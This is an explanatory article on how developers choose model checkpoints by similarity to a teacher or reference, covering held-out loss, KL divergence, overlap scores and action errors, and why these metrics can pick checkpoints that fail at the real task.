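# Choosing model checkpoints by similarity to a teacher or reference

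## Choosing a checkpoint before any person has judged it

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, a little at a time. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a complete model that can run on its own, and two checkpoints from the same training run can behave differently. Usually only one goes to users or to the next stage of training, and choosing it is called checkpoint selection.

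Developers very often choose a checkpoint before any person has looked at what the candidates do. They score each one by how closely it matches a reference (human demonstrations, texts or recorded actions) or a teacher, which is another model whose outputs the new model, the student, is trained to reproduce. Any such score is an imitation metric. The most common is held-out loss, also known as validation loss. Developers keep part of the reference material out of training, then compute the average negative log-probability that the checkpoint assigns to each token (a word or a piece of one) or action in it. A low loss means the checkpoint gave high probability to what the reference contains. Other imitation metrics count the words that a model's output shares with a reference text, or measure how far a robot's proposed movement is from the demonstrator's.

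### Where the candidates come from

A single training run can yield ten or more checkpoints to choose from. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, saved a copy of the model every 25 training steps and one more at the end. This gave them 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run, depending on its length, and 1,038 over 75 runs. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained robot policies (models that choose a robot's next movements) on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of a single pick-and-place task, and repeated the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of a run. The 70 runs, with ten saved copies each, produced 700 checkpoints.

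The number of candidate checkpoints multiplies when a team varies the training settings. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) paired each of nine base models with each of four customers' datasets. For each of the 36 pairs, they planned 20 runs with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of the full weights, and 8 runs that trained all the weights. The runs differed in learning rate (how big each adjustment is) and batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment). The plan came to 1,008 runs, and they selected by validation loss.

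Testing different data mixes produces more candidates. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each category of data they were considering for their open language model, to see what each category contributed. The chosen candidate can also be an average of several checkpoints. Olmo 3's final supervised checkpoint is a weighted average of two checkpoints from runs with different learning rates, and the base model that Nvidia sent on to alignment training was also an average of several, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). People use "checkpoint" for a copy saved in the middle of a run, the final model from one of many runs, or an average, and the problem of choosing is the same in each case.

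### The pipeline, and where the filter sits

Most of these models are first trained by imitation. Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict, step by step, what a demonstrator did next. When this is done to a language model, using example answers from people or from a teacher, it is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If the examples come from a teacher, it is also distillation.

What happens afterwards is easiest to follow in a real case. OpenAI's InstructGPT is old by now, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents its stages as the canonical pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the details:

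1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts for 16 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data).
2. The researchers chose one supervised model to go forward.
3. Models produced several answers to each of a larger set of prompts, about 33,000 in all.
4. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairwise comparisons, so this is an efficient way to collect them.
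5. The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that predicts which answers people would prefer.
6. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the supervised model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The filter is step 2, and later steps depend heavily on it. The model it selects is both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the anchor for the penalty in step 6. Most of the answers that the contractors ranked also came from supervised models, so the choice of which models to sample shapes what the reward model can learn. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) describes household agents trained with the same sequence in a simulated 3D house, where human annotators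 marked good and bad moments in video. The team notes that human preferences "are estimated only for observed behaviours". If a discarded checkpoint did something useful that the chosen one never does, raters don't get to judge it.

Teams in production repeat the loop, with new comparisons and a new reward model each time. They can therefore use a reward model to choose the checkpoint in step 2, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they kept the supervised model with the highest reward-model score. A team on its first pass doesn't have this option, because a reward model exists only after people have judged something.

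A second version of the pipeline leaves out human raters. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers often run reinforcement learning straight after SFT and use the checker to provide the reward. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, describe this as the industry standard for reasoning models. They add that separate teams often own the two stages, each with its own metrics to improve, and that tuning both stages together costs too much. The SFT team therefore often hands over a model before anyone knows how well it will perform after reinforcement learning.

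Reinforcement learning can only work on attempts that the model already makes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to issue search queries but produced malformed ones every time, so all its attempts failed in the same way and the reward stayed flat. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts succeeded and could be reinforced. Coverage is how much probability a model gives to good outputs, and so how likely they are to appear among its samples. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A team that chooses at step 2 by held-out loss alone has not measured coverage, which can be narrow even when a checkpoint closely matches its reference.

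### Why people filter this way

Researchers choose checkpoints before any person has judged them mostly because human evaluation takes so much time. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), the same DeepMind team reports that judging one agent by live interaction took about 2,200 five-minute episodes. That is about 183 hours of a person's time per agent, or 5,500 hours for thirty candidates. The training code, however, computes losses and log-probabilities automatically as the agent trains.

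Each trial on a physical robot takes minutes of attention, and someone has to put the objects back by hand. Testing each of Cowling's 700 checkpoints ten times would have taken 7,000 trials. Cowling's comparison with the real arm covers 82 checkpoints and 930 trials, while it was practical to compute held-out scores for all 700. For the quickest policy, scoring a final checkpoint took about three minutes on one workstation. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) similarly describes human annotators for language models as costly and difficult to scale.

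Held-out loss has become a default, and Cowling calls it the standard offline signal for choosing checkpoints. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) tries a range of learning rates on each open-weight model and keeps the one with the lowest held-out validation loss, a choice so routine that the paper describes it in one sentence. Some people use offline scores more cautiously, to draw up a shortlist. *RACE* (2026), for example, proposes a new score for robot policies to concentrate hardware trials on a few promising candidates.

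This practice isn't universal, though. Chang and colleagues list two other common habits: scoring the answers a checkpoint generates on held-out questions, or keeping the last checkpoint. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, compared the results on a suite of benchmarks, and then asked each candidate what they call "vibe-test" questions. Evaluation, merging and confirming the choice took roughly another 12 hours. This work requires time and computation beyond training, and a team with less computing power or no trusted benchmark for its task may well skip it.

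### Objective, metric and goal

Held-out loss can cause confusion because it usually has the same formula as the quantity that training minimises, so it helps to distinguish three terms. The training objective is the quantity the training algorithm minimises. The selection metric is the number developers use to rank the checkpoints. The goal is whatever they want the model for.

Diffusion Policy, one of Cowling's policies, is trained to predict the random noise that the training code has mixed into a demonstrated movement. The obvious metric for selecting a checkpoint is the same calculation on 25 demonstrations that the policy never trained on. The goal is to get a green ball, lying between two red ones, into a basket, but this metric doesn't measure whether the ball ends up there.

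A large network can memorise its training examples, and its loss on them will then be very low whatever else it has learned. Measuring the loss on held-out data protects against this, but it doesn't fix an objective that is a poor proxy for the goal. Ouyang and colleagues make this point about language models in general, noting that predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

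The model also runs differently when held-out loss is computed than when people use it. To compute the loss, the code feeds the model the reference at every step, so a bad prediction at one step has no effect on the next. Users only see rollouts, where the model acts on its own outputs and an early mistake changes all its later inputs.

The three can come apart in various ways, as these supervised stages show:

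| Project | Training objective | Selection metric | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Neill and colleagues | predict answers that already pass the customer's evaluation | validation loss | new answers that pass it too |
| Ouyang and colleagues | predict the contractors' example answers | reward-model score | helpful, honest, harmless answers |
| Ettinger and colleagues | predict reasoning written by other models, such as DeepSeek R1 | benchmark suite, then hand-written questions | a model good at reasoning, code and chat |

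Only O'Neill and colleagues selected checkpoints by an imitation metric. Their conditions were unusually favourable because their reference answers had passed the test the customer cared about, whereas most reference data comes without that guarantee.

### Who says what is good

Testing whether a metric picks good checkpoints requires a measure of the goal that doesn't depend on the metric. In practice, that measure can come from a program, a person, or another model.

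A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run a piece of code against its tests. These checks take little effort to run and give the same result every time, but someone has to write the rules, which quickly become awkward to write outside mathematics and code. For the task of lifting an object in DeepMind's simulated house, the researchers had to specify how high counts as lifted, and whether that height depends on the object. Rules were even harder to write for questions with open-ended answers, such as "what are you looking at right now". Automatic checks can also measure success too narrowly. Agents that the team trained directly on its scripted tasks did well on those tasks but struggled with real people.

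Human raters are the natural judges when the goal is to be useful to people, but their judgments are noisy. The contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In the simulated house, people tended to give easier instructions to the less competent agents, which makes the agents harder to compare. A small group of raters also represents only its own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues say that their model reflects the preferences of their labellers and researchers, and they don't claim it reflects human values at large.

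The third option is a model judge, either a reward model or a language model instructed to grade. It can read far more output than people can. *SAGE* (2026) describes an AI search system whose developers vet up to hundreds of candidate models this way before any online test. Choosing candidates used to take two weeks and now takes three days. The judge also detected a 16% drop in one quality measure on searches for companies before the drop reached users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the new model may inherit the judge's biases.

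These judges can disagree, so a claim that held-out loss picks good checkpoints is incomplete until it says good according to whom.

When a team chooses a checkpoint by an imitation metric at step 2, the metric also determines which behaviours survive, even if nobody decided which ones should. Sorting by held-out loss has this effect, and it is hard for the team to notice from inside. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) describes a closely related problem: if an automatic metric is used to select which outputs people check, they tend not to see the faults that the metric can't detect.

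It also matters how far the filter's choices differ from those people would make if they had time to judge every candidate. The natural measure is the selection gap, which is the true quality of the best available checkpoint minus the true quality of the one with the best score. If the best of thirty checkpoints would succeed in 80% of trials and the chosen one succeeds in 65%, the gap is 15 points. A metric can rank most of the checkpoints badly and still leave no gap if it puts the best one first. The gap is also zero when all the candidates are equally good, even if the choice is random.

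## The similarity measures and how each is computed

Some similarity measures need only a file of reference text or recorded movements. Others need the teacher's probabilities, which a team can't get if the teacher's interface returns only text. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) calls distillation black-box when only the teacher's text is available and white-box when its probabilities are available too. Some measures also require the checkpoint to produce output. Generating answers takes longer than scoring a fixed text, and moving a robot takes longer still.

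In the formulas below, p is the probability the teacher (or whatever process produced the reference) assigns to an output, and q is the probability the checkpoint assigns to it. All logarithms are natural.

### Held-out loss and perplexity

For a held-out set containing N reference tokens:

held-out loss = −(1/N) Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the reference token at position t, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Suppose a reference answer has three tokens, and the checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The loss is the average of their negative logarithms, 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.15. This means the checkpoint was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity always rises with loss, so the two rank checkpoints identically.

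The code runs the network once over each reference answer to get the probabilities for every position. This step doesn't need a teacher, even if a teacher wrote the reference text. Loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is comparable across checkpoints of one model but not across models that split text differently.

Averaging over tokens also gives long answers more weight than short ones. *Paritok-4B* (Shi and Chen, 2026) describes a small model trained to shorten the files and tool outputs that coding agents read. To delete a useless passage, the model should output an empty wrapper of about 10 tokens, while a passage worth keeping takes about 200. Deletions made up around 30% of the training examples but supplied about 2% of the training signal. A held-out loss averaged in the same way will barely reflect whether the model deletes the right passages.

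### KL divergence to a teacher

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole probability distributions, and it has a direction:

forward KL = KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

reverse KL = KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) )

Forward and reverse KL each sum over every possible next token v, and the code then averages over positions in the text. Both are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Forward KL is large when the checkpoint gives little probability to a token the teacher often produces, while reverse KL is large when the checkpoint often produces a token the teacher almost never does.

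Forward KL is closely related to held-out loss. If the teacher wrote the reference text by sampling from its own probabilities, the expected loss is

expected held-out loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its output is. H(p) is the same for every checkpoint, so ranking by loss on the teacher's text amounts to ranking by forward KL. With human references, the same holds for the process that produced the human text, and Gu and colleagues accordingly describe loss on their test answers as essentially forward KL to the data. A team with nothing but the teacher's text can therefore rank checkpoints by forward KL, although it can't work out the value itself.

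Reverse KL cannot be estimated from the teacher's samples alone, because it requires the teacher's probabilities for the checkpoint's own outputs. *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models* (2018) makes the same point about demonstrators in general, saying that forward KL is the only feasible direction if you can only sample the expert's actions.

The choice of text matters as well as the direction. Teams usually compute forward KL on reference text and reverse KL on text the student has written. On-policy distillation is based on the second pairing: the student writes an answer, the teacher scores each token, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. *ErrOPD* (2026) instead trains with forward KL on the student's own text. At each position, it draws one token from the teacher and computes the student's loss on that token. This doesn't require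 the teacher's probabilities, but the teacher has to be running and has to accept the student's half-finished answers.

Computing the full sum is expensive. The Qwen models in many of these studies have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so an answer of 1,000 tokens requires 152 million probabilities from the teacher. There are two common ways to reduce this:

- **Sampled token.** The code computes log( q(y) / p(y) ) only for the token y that the student actually wrote. Single values are noisy and can be negative, but they average out to the reverse KL. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, use this method, which takes one teacher probability per token, or 1,000 for the same answer.
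- **Top-k.** The code sums over only the k tokens that the student ranks highest. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) both set k to 16, which brings the count to 16,000. Anything outside the top k drops out of the score.

### Top-1 agreement

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the checkpoint's most probable token is also the teacher's. Computing it requires only the teacher's most probable token at each position. If the teacher generated the text by always picking its most probable token, the text already contains these tokens.

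The measure ignores how confident either model is, and a model can score fairly well on it by accident. Shi and Chen computed a similar agreement rate for whether to keep or delete a passage, and their released checkpoint agreed with its teacher on 49% of 100 passages. The teacher kept 59% of them, so a model that kept every passage would have agreed more often.

### An example in which the measures disagree

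Suppose a question has three possible answers, and two students have learned from the same teacher:

| Answer | Teacher | Student X | Student Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The measures give these results:

| Measure | Student X | Student Y | Closer to the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 1.24 | 0.31 | Y |
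| Expected held-out loss on the teacher's answers | 1.98 | 1.05 | Y |
| Reverse KL | 0.58 | 0.78 | X |
| Top-1 agreement | yes | no | X |

X almost never gives answer B, which the teacher gives about half the time. In the forward KL, B contributes 0.49 × log(0.49/0.02), or 1.57, and answer A brings the total down to 1.24. Y gives answer C 30% of the time, though the teacher almost never gives it. In the reverse KL, C contributes 0.30 × log(0.30/0.01), or 1.02. The forward KL multiplies the term for C by the teacher's probability of 0.01, so the extra probability Y puts on C barely affects the result.

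Which student is better depends on what the answers are. If C is a dangerous instruction, a team that selects by held-out loss will choose the student that gives C in nearly a third of its replies. If all three answers are acceptable and users benefit from variety, Y may well be the better choice. The top-1 result could change with a small shift in the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher gives A only one percentage point more than B.

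The top-k shortcut can reverse the result. With k set to 2, the sum for Y covers only A and B, because C is Y's third choice. Y's score falls to −0.24, although a true KL divergence is never negative, while X stays at 0.58. Y now looks closer to the teacher by reverse KL too. Y's top two answers cover only 70% of its probability. Sixteen tokens will usually cover more, but a student with a long tail of unlikely, bad tokens can still look better than it is.

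### Overlap with a reference text

Overlap measures compare finished texts, so they need no probabilities from either model. BLEU comes from machine translation. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives its formula as

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

In this formula, pₙ is a precision rather than a teacher's probability. It is the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also appear in the reference. Each n-gram counts at most as often as the reference contains it, so repeating a matching word more often than that doesn't raise pₙ. BP is a brevity penalty, equal to 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output.

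ROUGE-L is one of several scores in *ROUGE* (2004), a package for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the output gives a precision P, and dividing by the length of the reference gives a recall R. The usual score combines them:

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

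Then there is chrF, which Popović (2015), in *chrF*, introduced for machine translation. It works on runs of characters, so a word with a different ending still earns partial credit:

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

P and R are precision and recall, each averaged over runs of one to six characters. Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* lists β = 2 as the default, which weights recall more heavily than precision.

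ROUGE-L and BLEU can differ greatly on a single sentence. Take "the ball is in the basket" as the reference and "the ball is not in the basket" as the output. The longest common sequence is all six words of the reference, so R is 1, P is 6/7 and ROUGE-L is 0.92, even though the meaning is reversed. For BLEU, six of the output's seven words match, as do four of its six word pairs and two of its five triples. No run of four words matches, so p₄ and the whole BLEU score are zero. For this reason, BLEU normally pools its counts over a whole test set before multiplying the precisions.

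Scoring takes almost no computation, but the checkpoint must first generate its answers one token at a time. The scores also vary with how randomly it samples. In their final evaluation, Gu and colleagues generated five answers to each prompt with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

### Errors in actions and distances between states

A robot's action is usually a list of numbers, such as joint positions, and many policies output the numbers without a probability. The simplest comparison gives the policy each state sₜ from a demonstration and measures how far its action π(sₜ) is from the demonstrator's action aₜ:

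mean squared error = (1/N) Σ ‖π(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |π(sₜ) − aₜ|

Squaring makes a single large error count for more. A policy that is wrong by 0.1 on each of four steps has the same mean absolute error as one that is exactly right on three steps and wrong by 0.4 on the fourth, but the second policy's mean squared error is four times as high (0.04 against 0.01). *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) tested several such measures on simulated robots, first rescaling every action coordinate to run from −1 to 1 so that a joint with a wide range of movement would not dominate the total. The calculation needs only recorded states and actions, so it can be done without running the robot.

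Another approach runs the policy and compares the states it visits with those the demonstrator visited. KL divergence works badly here because, as *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) explains, divergences of this family need the two sets of states to overlap. If the demonstrator's gripper always stops at exactly 0 cm, one policy's at 1 cm and another's at 10 cm, the KL divergence is infinite for both policies, although the first is much closer to the demonstrator.

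The Wasserstein distance doesn't have this problem. Think of each set of states as a pile of sand: the distance is the least average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. For the two grippers it is 1 cm and 10 cm. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) uses an equivalent formula:

W₁ = max over g of ( average of g(s) over the demonstrator's states − average of g(s) over the policy's states )

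where g can be any function whose value changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. The paper trains a network to play the part of g. Hussenot and colleagues instead used a standard approximation of the sand-moving problem. They measured straight-line distance between states after giving every coordinate the same spread. This took enough computation that they used 10 episodes for each measurement, against 50 for their other measures. They also note that camera images would first have to go through a network that turns them into suitable vectors.

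The distance between a learner and an expert depends on what is compared. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (2023) computed the distance over single states, over pairs of successive states, and over state-action pairs. For a simulated two-legged walker, the method that earned the better task reward was further from the expert when the distance was computed over state-action pairs.

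Hussenot and colleagues include one more measure, which checks only whether the policy stays in states similar to the demonstrator's. They fix one randomly initialised network and train another to reproduce its outputs on the demonstrator's states. They then run the policy. Where the trained network predicts badly, the policy has probably reached states that the demonstrator never visited.

The measures need the following:

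| Measure | Needed from the teacher or reference | What the checkpoint must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out loss, perplexity | text or recorded actions | score the reference |
| Forward KL, for ranking only | text sampled from the teacher | score the reference |
| Forward KL, exact value | teacher's probabilities | score the reference |
| Reverse KL | teacher's probabilities for the checkpoint's own text | generate answers |
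| Top-1 agreement | teacher's first choice at each position | score the reference |
| BLEU, chrF, ROUGE-L | text | generate answers |
| Action error | recorded states and actions | propose actions, without moving |
| Wasserstein distance between states | recorded states | act in the environment or a simulator |

### Selection rules that teams have reported

Gu and colleagues first fine-tuned each student on human-written answers and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They then distilled from the teacher for 5,000 steps using reverse KL, and chose the final checkpoint by its ROUGE-L score against 1,000 held-out human answers. They used ROUGE-L on the grounds that it tracks human judgement better than validation loss does. They therefore selected the final checkpoint for its similarity to human text, although the distillation objective measured similarity to the teacher.

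*TiME* (Schulmeister, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) selected checkpoints by how closely their internal workings, rather than their outputs, matched the teacher's. It trained small single-language models for tasks such as tagging parts of speech. Its distillation loss compares how strongly each token in a sentence relates to every other token, in three different senses. These relations form probability distributions over positions, so the loss is an equally weighted sum of three forward KL divergences. Computing it requires access to the teacher's internals, because output probabilities alone are not enough.

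Each run saved 20 checkpoints, and the team kept the one with the lowest distillation loss on text from outside the training data. This text came from the translation collection WMT24++ for most languages and from FLORES-200 for Irish, which WMT24++ lacks. The team wanted to avoid overfitted checkpoints, a particular risk for languages with little training text. Their medium-sized models kept 98.4% of the large teacher's average score, but the paper reports only the selected checkpoints, so it is unclear how much the selection rule contributed.

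Shi and Chen rejected loss as a selection rule, arguing that it measures agreement with one teacher output, not usefulness to a coding agent. They compared their last five checkpoints on 100 passages from unfamiliar code repositories. The final checkpoint was closest to the teacher by both chrF and ROUGE-L, but it shortened text the least and missed the most deletions. They released an earlier checkpoint, the only one to pass all four of their tests on real workloads. The score differences were small, and Shi and Chen say that using the scores alone would have led to yet another checkpoint.

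Several on-policy distillation projects from 2026 train students to match a teacher but don't use similarity to the teacher to choose a checkpoint. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests the student every 20 updates on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy over eight attempts per problem. AIME24 is also one of the final benchmarks, so the reported score on it is likely too high. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) avoids this by using 256 separate problems to choose among eight checkpoints. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) combines several teachers' skills in one student, scores the student's own rollouts on each skill, and keeps the checkpoint with the best average.

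These projects could score answers or task success automatically, which makes similarity to the teacher less useful for choosing checkpoints. In Acikgoz and colleagues' runs, reverse KL also kept falling after accuracy had peaked, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest reverse KL would have meant choosing one from after the accuracy peak. They found that validation loss may help earlier, in deciding how much SFT to do before distillation. When they varied the amount of SFT, the benefit levelled off after roughly 75 to 150 steps, and validation loss stopped improving at about step 100. They noticed this match only afterwards, for one student and one teacher, and suggest using the plateau in validation loss as a point to check whether more SFT still helps.

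A checkpoint can also match its teacher in how often it succeeds, even if their outputs differ. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) compares several stopping rules for distilling agents that carry out tasks. One keeps the checkpoint with the highest success rate in evaluation, another stops just before the first decline, and a third stops once the student's recent success rate reaches the teacher's. The third rule doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, but stopping there rules out any improvement beyond the teacher's level.

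Similarity can also guide the choice of teacher. In *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026), the student learns from a series of the teacher's own checkpoints. At each stage, the method picks the teacher checkpoint pⱼ with the smallest value of

KL(p_best‖pⱼ) + KL(q‖pⱼ)

where p_best is the best-performing teacher checkpoint and q is the student as it currently stands. A low first term means that the chosen teacher behaves much like the best one, and a low second term means that the student doesn't have far to go to match it.

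## What a similarity score rewards and what it cannot see

An imitation metric reduces thousands of comparisons to one number, and a checkpoint can score well without being good at the task. This can happen in at least five ways, and several can affect the same project.

### Routine steps outweigh decisive ones

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and only one of them decides whether it succeeds, such as the moment when a robot has to close its gripper. Two checkpoints have these scores:

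| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on each of the 999 routine steps | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Probability of the decisive action | 1% | 90% |
| Loss on the decisive step | 4.6 | 0.105 |
| Average loss over all 1,000 steps | 0.204 | 0.210 |

A team that selects by average loss will pick A, which nearly always fails. B is far better on the decisive step, but this lowers its average by only 0.0045, which is outweighed by A's slight advantage on the 999 routine steps. B would have the lower average only if its routine loss were below about 0.2045.

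*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* points out that the log-probability score DeepMind used for its household agents gives a null action, in which the agent does nothing, the same weight as a grasp, although an episode may contain one grasp among many null actions. The paper also describes an agent in a T-shaped maze, where the only choice that matters is whether to turn left or right at the end of the corridor. That choice hardly changes the average log-probability.

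In long documents, most words are predictable from the sentence they are in, and only a few depend on something many pages earlier. Fang et al. (2025), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, propose LongPPL, which computes perplexity on those few tokens alone. It finds them by comparing the model's predictions with a long context and with a short one. LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with performance on long-context benchmarks, much stronger than ordinary perplexity's. But measuring perplexity on selected tokens helps only if the rule for selecting them suits the task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried two versions of LongPPL on short reasoning problems and got rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

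Averaging can even hide a wrong answer almost completely. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this for a broad class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Suppose a model confidently copies a long string of zeros, and someone then changes the last zero to a one. One bit is so little of the input that the model's predictions hardly change, so it writes all zeros again and gets the last bit wrong. Even if the loss on that bit is 10, it adds only 0.001 to the average over 10,000 bits. The team saw the same pattern in a small transformer trained to copy and in Google's Gemma 3 4B, although Gemma's results were noisier because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

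### The model never has to recover from its own mistakes

In a rollout, unlike in held-out scoring, a mistake can lead the model to a state no demonstrator reached, where its training data gives it little guidance and another mistake is more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

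To see where the square comes from, suppose a policy has a small probability ε of making a mistake at each step of the demonstrator's path, and the task lasts T steps. In a bad case, the policy gets every step wrong after its first mistake. A mistake at the start then leads to about T mistakes, and one halfway through leads to about T/2. Multiplying these counts by ε and adding them up over every step where the first mistake could happen gives roughly εT²/2. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general upper limit as εT² and note that the total does grow this fast in some problems.

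Two checkpoints with the same held-out error can make very different numbers of mistakes when they run on their own. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each checkpoint makes a mistake on 0.1% of the demonstrator's steps. If the first always corrects itself on the next step, it will make 0.1 mistakes per run on average. If the second never recovers, so that every step after its first mistake is also wrong, it will make about 4.9. Even if the first checkpoint's error rate were 0.2%, it would make only 0.2 mistakes per run, but a team selecting by held-out error would choose the second.

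Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger, compares the policy with the expert in the states the policy itself reaches. The current policy runs, an expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the policy reached, and the next policy trains on all the data so far. After several rounds, DAgger keeps the policy that best matches the expert in the states that policy reaches. This is still selection by imitation, but it accounts for the policy's own mistakes. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the total extra cost is at most uεT, where ε is now the error rate on the policy's own path.

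But an expert has to be available to label those states, and the labels may not help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, methods like DAgger can't improve on behavioural cloning.

More recent theory is more favourable to behavioural cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with log loss can need no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one. They assume that the total reward per run stays within a fixed range, and that the family of possible policies includes the expert's and is not too complex. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not grow with the length of the task. Results for text generation were broadly similar but more mixed.

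Average held-out loss is still not a safe way to choose a checkpoint. Foster and colleagues' proof concerns whole runs, and log losses add up over a run. If the demonstrator is perfectly predictable, the total is the negative log-probability that the model takes all the demonstrator's actions, so a total near zero means the model will almost certainly match the demonstrator throughout. But checkpoint A's average of 0.204 over 1,000 steps adds up to 204, and with a total that large, we can't tell from the theory whether A or B will do better.

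The problem can be worse for robots that output continuous movements. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that a policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away quickly. Their result covers smooth policies that always respond to a state in the same way and learn only from expert data. Policies that plan several movements at once, or choose between distinct movements at random, can escape the problem, and Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this is part of why they are popular in robotics. Policies can also escape it if their demonstrations are sufficiently spread out.

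### Failures missing from the reference

A behavior that isn't in the reference raises a checkpoint's held-out loss only by taking probability away from the reference, so a rare failure barely changes the loss.

A customer-service model might answer exactly as its reference does 99% of the time but reveal another customer's address in the other 1% of replies. Its probability for each reference answer would fall by at most 1%, so the loss for the whole answer would rise by at most −log(0.99), or about 0.01. Over a 200-token answer, that is about 0.00005 per token. A team would not notice this difference, let alone reject the checkpoint over it.

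A model can score well even when most of its outputs are failures. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes an image model that uses a good model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. Its log-probability for a real image is at most log(100), or 4.61, lower than the good model's. On photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the difference between two models can be in the thousands, so the noise barely affects the ranking.

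The same arithmetic applies to text. A checkpoint that writes gibberish in 99% of its replies could lose only 0.023 per token on 200-token answers. Almost all of the penalty falls on the first few tokens, because the scoring code supplies the beginning of each reference answer and the checkpoint continues sensibly once a few sensible words are in place. Users don't supply those words, so they would mostly get gibberish. Theis and colleagues point out that the image model could still be excellent at filling in missing pixels, because the rest of the picture guides it as the first few words guide the checkpoint. Whether the score is misleading therefore depends on how people will use the model.

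Similarly, no number of held-out demonstrations like Cowling's could reveal an arm that never starts moving, because the demonstrator always moved. Reverse KL can detect both the gibberish and the leaked addresses if a teacher is available to score them.

### One reference where several answers would do

Most held-out sets contain a single reference answer for each prompt or situation, although other answers may be just as good. Suppose a robot has to go round an obstacle, and half the demonstrators steer one metre to the left while the other half steer one metre to the right. A policy that always goes right has a squared error of 0 on half the demonstrations and 4 on the rest, for an average of 2. A policy that drives straight ahead hits the obstacle, but its average squared error is only 1 because it is one metre off every time.

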